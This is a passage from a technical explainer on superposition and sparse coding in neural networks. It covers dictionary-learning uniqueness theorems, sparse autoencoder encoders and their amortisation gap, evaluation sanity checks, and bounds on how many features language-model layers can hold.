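| Unique answer (Hillar and Sommer) | Every 2k directions independent | At most d/2 | (k + 1) × number of possible supports |
| Unique answer (Spielman and colleagues) | m = d | A fixed fraction of d | d ln d |
| Algorithm (Spielman and colleagues) | m = d | √d | d² ln² d |
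| Algorithm (Arora, Ge and Moitra) | m > d, coherence μ | 1/(μ ln d), and at most m^(2/5) | (m²/k² + mk²) ln m |

For a million features with ten active, the last formula gives about 10¹¹ inputs, which is large but conceivable. The limit on k is a bigger problem, because a million random directions in 12,288 neurons have a coherence μ of about 0.063, which makes 1/(μ ln d) less than 2.

The guarantee also assumes that active values are positive or negative with an average of zero, that none are close to zero, and that features are active together at most a constant factor more often than chance. The features that researchers look for in language models usually have non-negative values and are often strongly related. A second theorem by Arora, Ge and Moitra drops the zero-average condition, but its limit on k is about 1/√μ, which is stricter when μ is very small. In this example the limit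 is about 4, still below ten.

Alternating methods often succeed where these theorems don't apply. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) notes that simple heuristics outperformed the earlier algorithms that had guarantees. It proves that some forms of alternating minimisation work almost up to the sparsity limit that applies when decoding with a known, low-coherence dictionary.

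### Word senses

In the study of polysemy described earlier, Arora and colleagues used K-SVD to represent each word vector with at most five of about 2,000 directions. They chose that number by running the algorithm repeatedly from random starting points. Many directions from one run closely matched directions from another, and merging the duplicates from two runs still left about 2,000. The researchers removed about 100 that had no clear meaning.

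A direction's meaning can be judged from the words with the nearest vectors. For "tie", these were:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The first group refers to the item of clothing and the third to the drawn match. The opera group is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two directions for a word are often wrong. Allowing more directions per word mostly added noise.

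They also ran several tests with real words. In one, they calculated a vector for each dictionary sense of a word from its definition and example sentences. The additive model predicts that the word's vector lies close to the space spanned by these sense vectors. The cosine of the angle between the word's vector and that space averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. With three senses in 300 dimensions, the cosine for a random vector would be about 0.1.

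Another test, called a police lineup, used 200 words with 704 senses in total. For each word, the algorithm had to pick out the true senses from 20 candidates, each described by eight related words. When it chose four, 65 per cent of its choices were right and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. The test measures more than the learned directions, because 2,000 of them are too coarse to distinguish all the senses and the scoring also used the original word vectors.

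The uniqueness theorems require far more data than was available. With 2,000 features and five active at a time, Hillar and Sommer's condition requires more than 10¹⁵ vectors, but the vocabulary contained only tens of thousands of words. The agreement between runs is therefore evidence that the directions are stable, but no theorem guarantees that they are the only possible ones.

### Why the activations might be additive in the first place

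Uniqueness theorems assume that h = Wx. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), published in revised form as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues try to derive this assumption from how networks learn. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate each image through some complicated function. Reizinger and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on this process, a network that classifies the images as well as possible represents the hidden variables up to a linear map. Sparse coding would undo the linear map, and tests with people would show whether the results are interpretable.

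As an illustration, they added a vision network's activations for an image of an elephant to those for an image of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for an image containing both. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels.

The two mathematical steps still rest on incompatible assumptions. The linear-map theorem requires as many neurons as hidden variables, but superposition means having fewer. Theorems of this kind also often assume that all the variables vary at once, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. Their argument makes the additive model more plausible for trained networks but doesn't prove it for a layer in superposition.

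### Atomic features

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same m and k. In practice nobody knows either number, so a dictionary with different values might describe the activations just as well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that such alternatives are limited. They assume that the true dictionary never shrinks a 2k-sparse vector by more than a fixed factor (the lower bound in restricted isometry) and that every set of k features occurs together with sufficiently varied values.

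Any other dictionary that meets the same kind of isometry condition and describes every input exactly must then use at least k features on some input. If it has fewer than m directions, it must use at least 2k features on some input. If it has exactly m directions and never uses more than k features at once, it is the original dictionary with its directions in a different order.

A simple case shows why a rival needs more features. Suppose we replace the direction for "tree" with one for "tree beside a pavement", w₁ + w₂, and keep w₂ for "pavement". A scene with both a tree and a pavement now needs one feature instead of two, but a tree in a field becomes (w₁ + w₂) − w₂, which needs two instead of one. The full proof links each true direction to the rival directions needed to build it. It then uses Hall's theorem, a result about matching the members of two groups, to show that a rival with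 fewer than 2k active features must have at least m directions.

The paper also considers learned dictionaries that are too small. If such a dictionary has m′ directions, the correct k and a nearly optimal error, it approximately recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features less common than the m′-th most common. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², this guarantees the recovery of only about √m′ features, although simulations recovered far more.

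Peng and colleagues tested three consequences with sparse autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features. They trained the autoencoders on the outputs of two embedding models, each of which turns a text into a single vector.

- Features from small dictionaries should reappear in larger ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, where a match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
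- Dictionaries trained on different data should have features in common. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.
- Large dictionaries should contain both broad features and their special cases. For word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes.

Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not chance. They are weaker evidence that the matching directions are the model's true features. The theory doesn't predict what percentage should match, and the dictionaries all came from the same training method, which could produce the same directions even if they aren't the true features. Some of the five training sets in the second comparison also overlapped, but the principal components came from the same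 data and matched much less often, so the overlap alone cannot explain the result.

### What sparse coding returns when its assumptions fail

A dictionary-learning algorithm returns m directions even when the activations do not come from a sparse dictionary. If the activations are random noise with equal variance in every direction, rotating a good dictionary gives another with the same expected error, so infinitely many dictionaries are equally good. The one the algorithm returns depends on the sample and the starting point, so repeated runs give different results. Comparing runs, as Arora and colleagues did, can therefore expose this failure. Similar results across runs are weaker evidence that a sparse dictionary exists, because noise that varies mainly along a few axes can lead every run to return directions near those axes.

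Even if the dictionary exists, the algorithm can return mixtures of features when their combinations are not varied enough. If two features always occur together in fixed proportions, the algorithm will usually learn a single direction for both, a weighted sum of their two directions. More data of the same kind would not separate them.

Features that form a hierarchy also violate the variety condition. Suppose that feature 2, "dog", is active only when feature 1, "pet", is active. For any number λ,

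x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = (x₁ + λx₂)w₁ + x₂(w₂ − λw₁).

Both sides use two features when the pet is a dog and one when it is not. If λ is positive, the new values are non-negative too. The data can therefore show when "dog" is active, but they cannot determine its direction, which could be w₂ minus any positive multiple of w₁ (rescaled to length 1). Peng and colleagues prove their hierarchical result for the pattern of activity, not for the directions.

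The learned directions also depend on the assumed dictionary size and sparsity. If a dictionary has only two directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat", the best choice is roughly "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither responds to all pets. Peng and colleagues observed this with words that begin with "a". A small dictionary had one feature for all of them, medium-sized ones split it into features for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap", and the largest had both the general feature and the specific ones. When they allowed more features to be active at once, the medium-sized dictionaries kept the general feature.

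In a dictionary with 4,096 features, they also found one that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The dictionary with 131,072 features had a separate feature for each. If they had seen only the smaller dictionary, they could not have told whether the model itself mixed these meanings or the dictionary was too small to separate them.

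## Sparse autoencoders as one-step sparse coding

K-SVD and similar algorithms solve a new sparse coding problem for every activation vector in every round. Sparse autoencoders, which Peng and colleagues used in their experiments, replace this step with a single pass through a small network. Researchers can therefore train them on hundreds of millions of activation vectors, but the single pass is less accurate than a good sparse decoder.

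### The encoder as a thresholding step

A sparse autoencoder computes its feature values x̂ and its reconstruction ĥ as follows:

x̂ = σ(Vᵀ(h − b₀) + b)

ĥ = Ŵx̂ + b₀

The columns of V are the encoder's probe vectors, and the columns of Ŵ are the decoder's feature directions. The constant b₀ recentres the activations, and b sets a threshold for each feature. The function σ is usually either ReLU or TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts V, Ŵ and the constants by gradient descent to make the average of

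|h − ĥ|² + λ(|x̂₁| + … + |x̂ₘ|)

as small as possible. TopK autoencoders can do without the penalty, because they limit the number of active features directly.

This is a standard sparse coding objective. Iterative soft thresholding, restricted to non-negative values, would find x for a known dictionary W by repeating

x ← ReLU(x + ηWᵀ(h − Wx) − ηλ),

where η is the step size. If x starts at zero, the first step gives ReLU(ηWᵀh − ηλ). This is a ReLU encoder with probes V = ηW and every bias equal to −ηλ. Iterative hard thresholding produces a TopK encoder in the same way.

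Later steps matter because they compare the reconstruction with the activations and correct the difference. For red with some green, (1, 0.4, 0), the first step of hard thresholding gives (0.8, 0, 0), which leaves out the green. The second step finds the green, but an encoder that copies only the first step misses it.

In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed the learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (LISTA), which turns each iteration of soft thresholding into a network layer that computes Ax + Bh and then applies a soft threshold. Ordinary iterative soft thresholding uses A = I − ηWᵀW and B = ηWᵀ in every iteration, while LISTA learns separate matrices and thresholds for each layer. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 10 to 20 learned layers can match the quality of more than 100 iterations of an accelerated soft-thresholding method. The matrix A contains the overlaps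 between features, so the Ax term can cancel the false readings that one active feature causes in others. This term is zero in the first layer because x starts at zero, so a one-layer encoder cannot make these corrections.

### The amortisation gap

Statisticians call this approach amortised inference. The encoder is trained once, and then takes little computation to apply to each new input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's feature values and the best sparse values for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

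O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-step encoder cannot always recover the correct feature values when m exceeds d and two or more features can be active. Suppose that ReLU(Vᵀh) always returned the correct non-negative values, and let C = VᵀW. Activating feature i alone at strength 1 shows that Cᵢᵢ = 1. If features i and j are both active at strength 1, the reading for feature i is 1 + Cᵢⱼ, which must still equal 1, so Cᵢⱼ = 0. Since this holds for every pair, C is the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m. But V and W each have d rows, so the rank of C is at most d, which is less than m. Adding biases does not help, because an encoder that returns the correct value for a feature at two different positive strengths must have a bias of zero for that feature.

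The theorem rules out recovering exact values on every sparse input, but it allows small errors, or correct supports on most inputs, which a threshold can achieve with enough neurons.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with m = 16, d = 8 and k = 3. They scored each method by the average correlation between its feature values and the true ones. When they trained encoders directly on the true values, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-step encoder. When the methods had to learn the directions too, full sparse coding scored more than 10 per cent higher than the autoencoder. The hidden layer's advantage was slightly larger at m = 1,000, d = 200 and k = 20.

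The results were less clear for the language model GPT-2. O'Neill and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe 500 features from each method, and scored how well the descriptions predicted when a feature was active. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, but only about 0.6 for both the one-step encoder and sparse coding. The team had not optimised sparse coding for data of this size, and sparse coding reconstructed the activations less accurately than the autoencoder did.

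### Unfamiliar combinations of features

An encoder learns shortcuts that fit the combinations of features in its training data, so new combinations are a harder test. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this with synthetic data. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test. A classifier had to tell from the estimated feature values whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

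An iterative solver given the true directions reached about 97 per cent accuracy for every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 features. A classical alternating method that had to learn the directions reached about 92 per cent with up to 500 features, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe on the raw activations. Autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

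Replacing the one-step encoder with an iterative solver, while keeping the autoencoders' directions fixed, made little difference. The correlation between the recovered and true feature values was still only about 0.15 to 0.4. The alternating method, which learned its own directions, reached 0.75 to 0.95, so most of the error came from the directions. The encoder may still be the underlying cause, because training fits the directions to the feature values the encoder produces. When the alternating method started from the directions of a TopK autoencoder with 100 features, it raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds.

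That starting value of 0.87 is an exception to the general pattern. TopK scored only 0.35 to 0.45 in another of the paper's experiments, also with 100 features, so it is unclear how far TopK falls short at this size. With 5,000 features, neither the autoencoders nor the alternating method found the right directions. The directions they learned had an average cosine similarity of between about 0.2 and 0.35 with the true ones.

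On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, classifiers averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy with features from the alternating method, 94.6 per cent with TopK features and 95.6 per cent with the raw activations. The tests did not deliberately include unfamiliar combinations, so they show only that iterative sparse coding is practical with 16,384 features and slightly better than TopK.

### Encoders that take more steps

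Costa, Fel and colleagues built an autoencoder whose encoder performs matching pursuit (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025). Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, matching pursuit never refits the earlier values. After two steps on red with some green, it has the right colours but the wrong amounts, (0.8, 0.3, 0).

They tested it on 20 synthetic features arranged in a tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Autoencoders with ReLU or BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, learned child directions that were tilted towards their parents. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which must also reconstruct the activations from smaller parts of its dictionary, separated the levels of the tree but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true directions did not have. Matching pursuit recovered the relations both between levels and between siblings, unless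 the siblings overlapped strongly.

The true parent and child directions in this test were perpendicular. Matching pursuit favours such arrangements, because subtracting a feature leaves a residual perpendicular to its direction. When a child is active only if its parent is, the data cannot determine the child's direction, so the method succeeds here because its assumption of perpendicular directions is correct. It would probably do worse if the true directions were not perpendicular. Costa and colleagues present the design as suited to one kind of structure, not as a better autoencoder in general.

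On four image models, matching pursuit explained more variance than the standard autoencoders with the same number of active features. It can also take more steps after training, and no step increases the error. A TopK autoencoder can get worse if k changes after training.

Vompa added iterative hard thresholding to a TopK autoencoder. The usual encoder provides a first estimate, and each further step is a round of hard thresholding with a learned step size.

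Vompa compared the encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active features and four times as many features as neurons. The added loss is how much the model's prediction error increases when reconstructions replace its activations.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
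| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 more steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 more steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

The last two encoders need equal amounts of computation. Both clearly improve on a single step on CLIP, but only matching pursuit does on Qwen3-4B, where 16 steps of hard thresholding increase the added loss. Vompa attributes this to the language model's steeply falling feature values, which favour greedy selection. A few extremely large values would also explain why the variance explained is almost the same in every row while the added loss varies threefold.

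### When training finds the true features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified autoencoder that uses the same vectors as probes and directions and has no biases or sparsity penalty. It assumes that features are non-negative and independently active, and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. As the probability that a feature is active approaches zero, the true directions minimise the loss and the encoder returns the correct values. Nearly every non-empty input then has a single active feature, and ReLU removes all the interference it causes.

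The condition on overlaps limits the theorem to at most two features per neuron, because at most 2d directions can have no positive overlaps among them.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique, apart from the order of the features, when the autoencoder has exactly m features. Uniqueness can fail without a sparsity penalty. Suppose four features lie in a plane as two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions. If we rotate the autoencoder's four directions by 45 degrees, it still reconstructs every point perfectly, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a along each rotated axis, but every learned direction is 45 degrees from the nearest true one. A penalty would favour the true directions, because they represent a single feature of strength 1 with values that sum to 1, instead of the 1.41 that the rotated directions need.

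For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues give examples in which the recovered values shrink or vanish. In one, two features with opposite directions have values 1 and 0.8, and the encoder returns 0.2 and 0. The activations contain only the difference of 0.2, so a better encoder could not recover the original values either. In other cases, such as red with some green, the one-step encoder causes the error, because a sparse decoder would recover the values.

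Earlier guarantees cover realistic training but assume a favourable starting point. O'Neill and colleagues describe results from 2018 and 2019 in which training preserves or improves recovery on typical inputs, provided that the encoder's weights begin close to the true dictionary and the feature values come from a suitable random distribution. Peng and colleagues' theorem about dictionaries that are too small does not require such a starting point, but it assumes a nearly optimal error and does not show that gradient descent achieves one.

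### What good reconstruction proves

The rotated directions show that if any number of features can be active, perfect reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the true features. Any layer of d neurons can be reconstructed perfectly in the same way with 2d features, two for each neuron. Under a strict sparsity limit, exact reconstruction of sufficiently varied data is much stronger evidence, because of Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. But the theorem does not cover approximate reconstruction, and real autoencoders leave some error.

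*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its input without finding the directions that generated it. The researchers generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. The BatchTopK autoencoder matched three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, so the data contained enough information to recover the directions.

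When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so recovering them does little to reduce the training loss.

These levels of variance explained are not high for so large a dictionary. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best one typically accounts for about a tenth of a vector's squared length. By a rough estimate, 20 of them chosen greedily would explain over 80 per cent of the variance of pure noise. Reconstruction quality is therefore informative only when compared with what unrelated directions could achieve.

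### Random directions as a control

Korznikov and colleagues made that comparison on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features for 2,304 neurons. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

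The autoencoders with restricted movement scored close to fully trained ones. They explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for the fully trained ones. Written descriptions of their features predicted when the features were active with 87 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent. Classifiers that used a single feature to detect a concept scored 0.69, against 0.72. In a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

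A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a target can then reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. These directions could therefore reflect a good deal of learning.

Completely fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did worse on two of the tests. They explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. On concept detection they matched the trained autoencoder at one sparsity level, both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. The encoder could also still learn when each feature should be active.

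So training the directions improves reconstruction and editing, but high scores on these tests do not establish that the directions are the network's own. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Separately, Shi and colleagues argue that a feature people can describe well need not be one the network uses.

Agreement between separately trained dictionaries is harder to explain by random starting points. If two directions start at random and each turns 37 degrees towards the same target, their cosine similarity will typically be only about 0.36. Peng and colleagues counted only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7 as matches and still found many, so if their dictionaries started independently, the matching directions must usually have turned more than 37 degrees. However, they used different models and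 training methods, so their result does not show how far the directions moved in Gemma-2-2B.

### Could a network read what an autoencoder cannot?

A one-step encoder can miss features that an iterative decoder would find, and a network with many layers might contain such a decoder. Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Renpu Liu and coauthors that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can implement algorithms like LISTA. A transformer could therefore pack features too densely for a one-step encoder to recover, and decode them over several layers.

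It is unknown whether any language model does this, as Vompa states. The proof concerns what transformers can compute, not what they learn in ordinary training. Costa and colleagues regard the better reconstructions from matching pursuit as indirect evidence for features that a linear map cannot read. But an iterative encoder would also reconstruct ordinary features more accurately, as it does on synthetic data, so better reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Stronger evidence would be a feature that an iterative decoder finds and every one-step probe misses, together with an experiment showing that changing the feature changes the output of later layers.

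## What the bounds allow at the size of real language models

The exponential counts of features in earlier sections hold the number of active features k fixed while the total m grows. Elhage and colleagues instead fix the probability p that a feature is active. About k = pm features are then active on a typical input, and the compressed-sensing rate becomes

d ≈ k ln(m/k) = m · p ln(1/p).

The factor p ln(1/p) does not depend on m, so the number of features is proportional to the number of neurons. With k fixed, the same formula gives m = k exp(d/k), so the number of features grows exponentially with d.

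The second column of the table sets the unknown constant in the rate to 1. The third column uses the boundary formula of Amelunxen and colleagues, which gives the actual constant for basis pursuit with a random dictionary and typical inputs.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Features per neuron, constant taken as 1 | Features per neuron, basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
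| 0.01 | 22 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 145 | 106 |

At p = 0.01, a layer of 12,288 neurons could therefore hold about 267,000 features, far fewer than the 10²⁶ directions that fit if overlaps of up to 0.1 are allowed.

Elhage and colleagues interpret the formula using information theory. The surprisal of an event with probability p is ln(1/p), so the formula multiplies the expected number of active features by the surprisal of each. They consider the linear limit good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, but note that the limit rises steeply as features become rarer.

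Simpler readouts benefit less when features are rare. For a threshold at 1/2 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the typical-case formula allows 12,288 neurons to hold about 92,000 features at p = 0.001. At p = 0.01 it allows only 10,500, so giving each feature its own neuron would be better. In the worst-case formula, substituting k = pm turns k² ln m into p²m² ln m, so the number of features grows slightly more slowly than √d and wider layers hold fewer features per neuron.

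Real features presumably differ in frequency. If they are active independently, the information needed to specify which ones are active is the sum of the information for each feature, so a natural extension is to assume that a feature active with probability p requires p ln(1/p) neurons. A feature active on 1 per cent of inputs then needs 0.046 neurons, and one active on a millionth of inputs needs about 3,300 times fewer. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the total number of neurons required stays bounded however many features there are. The linear limit therefore applies to adding features about as common as the existing ones, and a layer might still hold very many rare ones.

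### Three formulas and three published autoencoders

Nobody knows m and k for a real language model, but published sparse autoencoders give us values to try. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides autoencoders for seven language models. Each autoencoder is trained on the vector that one layer passes to the next, and uses TopK, so k is the same for every token.

The table gives the number of neurons each formula requires. The second formula uses an error limit ε of 1/2 and a failure probability δ of 1 per cent, and the first and third use a constant of 1. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token.

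| Model | Neurons d | Features m | Active k | Sparse decoder: k ln(m/k) | Typical linear reading: (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | Worst-case linear reading: k² ln m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 | 370 | 6,600 | 28,000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 100 | 670 | 13,300 | 113,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | 720 | 13,700 | 118,000 |

All three autoencoders satisfy the first formula easily. Using the actual constant for basis pursuit on typical inputs raises the requirements by less than 40 per cent, and all three still meet them.

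None satisfies the third. In the second row, the formula requires more neurons than there are features. The formula gives a sufficient number of neurons, so having fewer does not prove that a linear readout must fail. That conclusion comes from the explicit lower bound based on matrix rank. For feature values between −1 and 1 and an error limit of 1/2, the bound requires at least 8,400, 24,500 and 28,500 neurons, so no choice of directions and probes could read every input with that many active features.

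The autoencoders also fail the second formula, but that formula assumes a threshold at 1/2. With the best threshold, the leading-order result of Li and colleagues requires about 2,900, 6,100 and 6,200 neurons, and their finite-size correction lowers these figures to about 2,000, 4,300 and 4,400. The first autoencoder meets the requirement with or without the correction, the second meets it only with the correction, and the third fails in both cases.

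The formulas also count even one wrong reading among the m features as a failure. Suppose the directions are random and every active feature has strength 1. For Qwen3.5-27B with 100 active features, a well-placed threshold would give fewer than one error per input on average. For the mixture-of-experts model, a threshold of 0.8 would miss about 18 of the 100 active features and wrongly report about 19 inactive ones. A network might tolerate the first error rate, and perhaps the second, depending on what later layers do with the readings.

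### The answer depends on the autoencoder's settings

This comparison is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the researchers who trained the autoencoders chose m and k. *Qwen-Scope* offers both k = 50 and k = 100 for the same layers of Qwen3.5-27B, and the typical-case requirement is twice as large at k = 100.

The choice is wider still in the autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. For selected layers, the dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features, and the training penalty pulls the average number of active features towards a preset target of 10, 50 or 150. Depending on the settings, the typical-case formula requires from 1,200 to 23,000 neurons for the same layer of the same model. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to one of these releases, generally recommends dictionaries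 of 64,000 or 256,000 features because they are useful sizes, not as an estimate of how many features the model has.

The worst-case and typical-case formulas also cannot be compared directly, because only the typical-case formula includes its constant. With a million features and ten active, the worst-case formula gives 1,400 neurons and the typical-case formula gives 1,500, although a guarantee for every input cannot need fewer neurons than one for typical inputs. With its constant included, the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs the 22,000 neurons given earlier.

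The typical-case formula also assumes random directions, which, as Vompa acknowledges, a language model need not have. Despite these problems, the formulas show that measuring how many features are active at once (k) would be more informative than measuring the total number of features (m), because a hundredfold error in m matters less than a twofold error in k. With 5,120 neurons, raising m from ten million to a billion lowers the largest k only from about 520 to 340 in the sparse-decoder formula, and from 29 to 24 in the typical-case formula.

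### Estimating the number of features from entropy

Bereska and colleagues try to measure superposition without choosing m and k directly. They run a sparse autoencoder on many inputs and add up the absolute values of each feature's activations. Dividing by the total over all features gives feature i a share sᵢ, and the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If n features have equal shares, F is n. If three features have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, F is about 2.8. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and count a layer as in superposition when the ratio exceeds 1.

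The measure was tested on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. Estimates that used only the autoencoders' activations had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values taken from the networks' weights, which show directly how much the features overlap.

A second test checked whether F always grows with the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. On a task with a known, limited set of meaningful features, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept rising because the autoencoder split features into finer and finer pieces. So F still depends on a training setting, though less directly than a count of dictionary entries does.

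In small transformers, F settled at 12 features for reversing sequences and 10 for sorting them. When Bereska and colleagues compressed these networks to fewer dimensions than that, performance got worse and F did not rise above the number of dimensions. They suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input. That would fit the fixed-density argument, which allows little superposition when p is large.

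Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model. The counts were highest in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that apply a nonlinear function to every neuron, and lowest in its attention blocks. In one early MLP block, 21,000 autoencoder features were active at least occasionally. They give the effective number as 5,600 in the text but as 10,000, or 20 per neuron, in a figure caption. Either figure would mean substantial superposition, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the two disagree.

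Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this is hard to take literally. If two independent features account for 99 and 1 per cent of the total activation, F is 1.06, but storing both in perpendicular directions takes two neurons. F also stays the same if every feature becomes ten times rarer, although rarity makes superposition possible in the other formulas. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks analysed in the same way, not as an absolute count.

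### Numerical precision

If neurons could store numbers with unlimited precision, a single neuron could hold any number of on–off features. The features could have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the neuron would store the sum of the weights of the active ones. A total of 5 can only mean that the first and third are active. This encoding is linear, but a small error can change which features seem active. If a total of 3 is misread as 4, the third feature seems to be active alone, when in fact only the first two are. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so it can distinguish all combinations of at most 16 such features.

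Shi and colleagues give the general limit on how many messages d neurons can distinguish. If each activation lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least r to be told apart, the limit is (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ messages, or d log₂(1 + 2R/r) bits.

For the mixture-of-experts model, specifying which 100 of 131,072 features are active takes about 1,175 bits. Its 2,048 activations could hold 3,246 bits even if each had only three distinguishable levels. Adding an 8-bit value for each active feature raises the requirement to about 1,975 bits, which is still less than one bit per activation. The number format used to store the activations therefore does not limit superposition at this size.

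Noise could limit how many active features can be identified. If independent, normally distributed noise as strong as the signal affects every neuron, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel allows at most half a bit per neuron, or 1,024 bits across 2,048 neurons. No encoding or decoder could then reliably identify an arbitrary set of 100 active features. The number of usable bits depends on how much of the activation vector behaves like noise to the layers that read it, which can't be determined from the storage format.

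A nonlinear encoder can use precision more efficiently than adding directions. Elhage and colleagues give an example that packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into one number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal place stores a rounded x, and the remaining places store y. An ordinary network cannot compute the jumps in this function exactly, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Even an approximate version with Z = 3 reconstructed uniformly distributed numbers with less error than keeping one of them or storing their average.

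The drawback of this compression is its sensitivity to errors. In this example, any error in t becomes ten times larger in y, and a small error near a multiple of 0.1 can change both numbers. Vompa makes a similar point about storing active features as a list of index numbers, where one corrupted index refers to an unrelated feature. Elhage and colleagues think it unlikely that models use nonlinear compression widely. If a model did, the bounds for the additive model would not limit how many features it could store, but the limit on distinguishable messages would still apply.

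## Learned feature directions compared with random and optimal ones

Most of the limits above assume either random feature directions or the best possible ones. Training adjusts the directions to reduce a loss, so they need not resemble either. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó compare trained dictionaries with both, measuring the average squared interference under each dictionary's best linear readout. Every dictionary they took from a trained model had slightly more interference than random directions.

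### A floor for every linear readout

As before, let C = VᵀW be the table of responses of each probe to each feature, with the probes scaled so that the diagonal entries are 1. The other entries are the interference coefficients. The derivation of the Welch bound carries over if the singular values of C, the factors by which it stretches space along suitable axes, replace the eigenvalues. They sum to at least m, the sum of the diagonal entries, and at most d of them are nonzero, so the squares of all the entries of C sum to at least m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

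average squared interference ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

The right-hand side is the square of the Welch bound, but this floor holds for any choice of probes.

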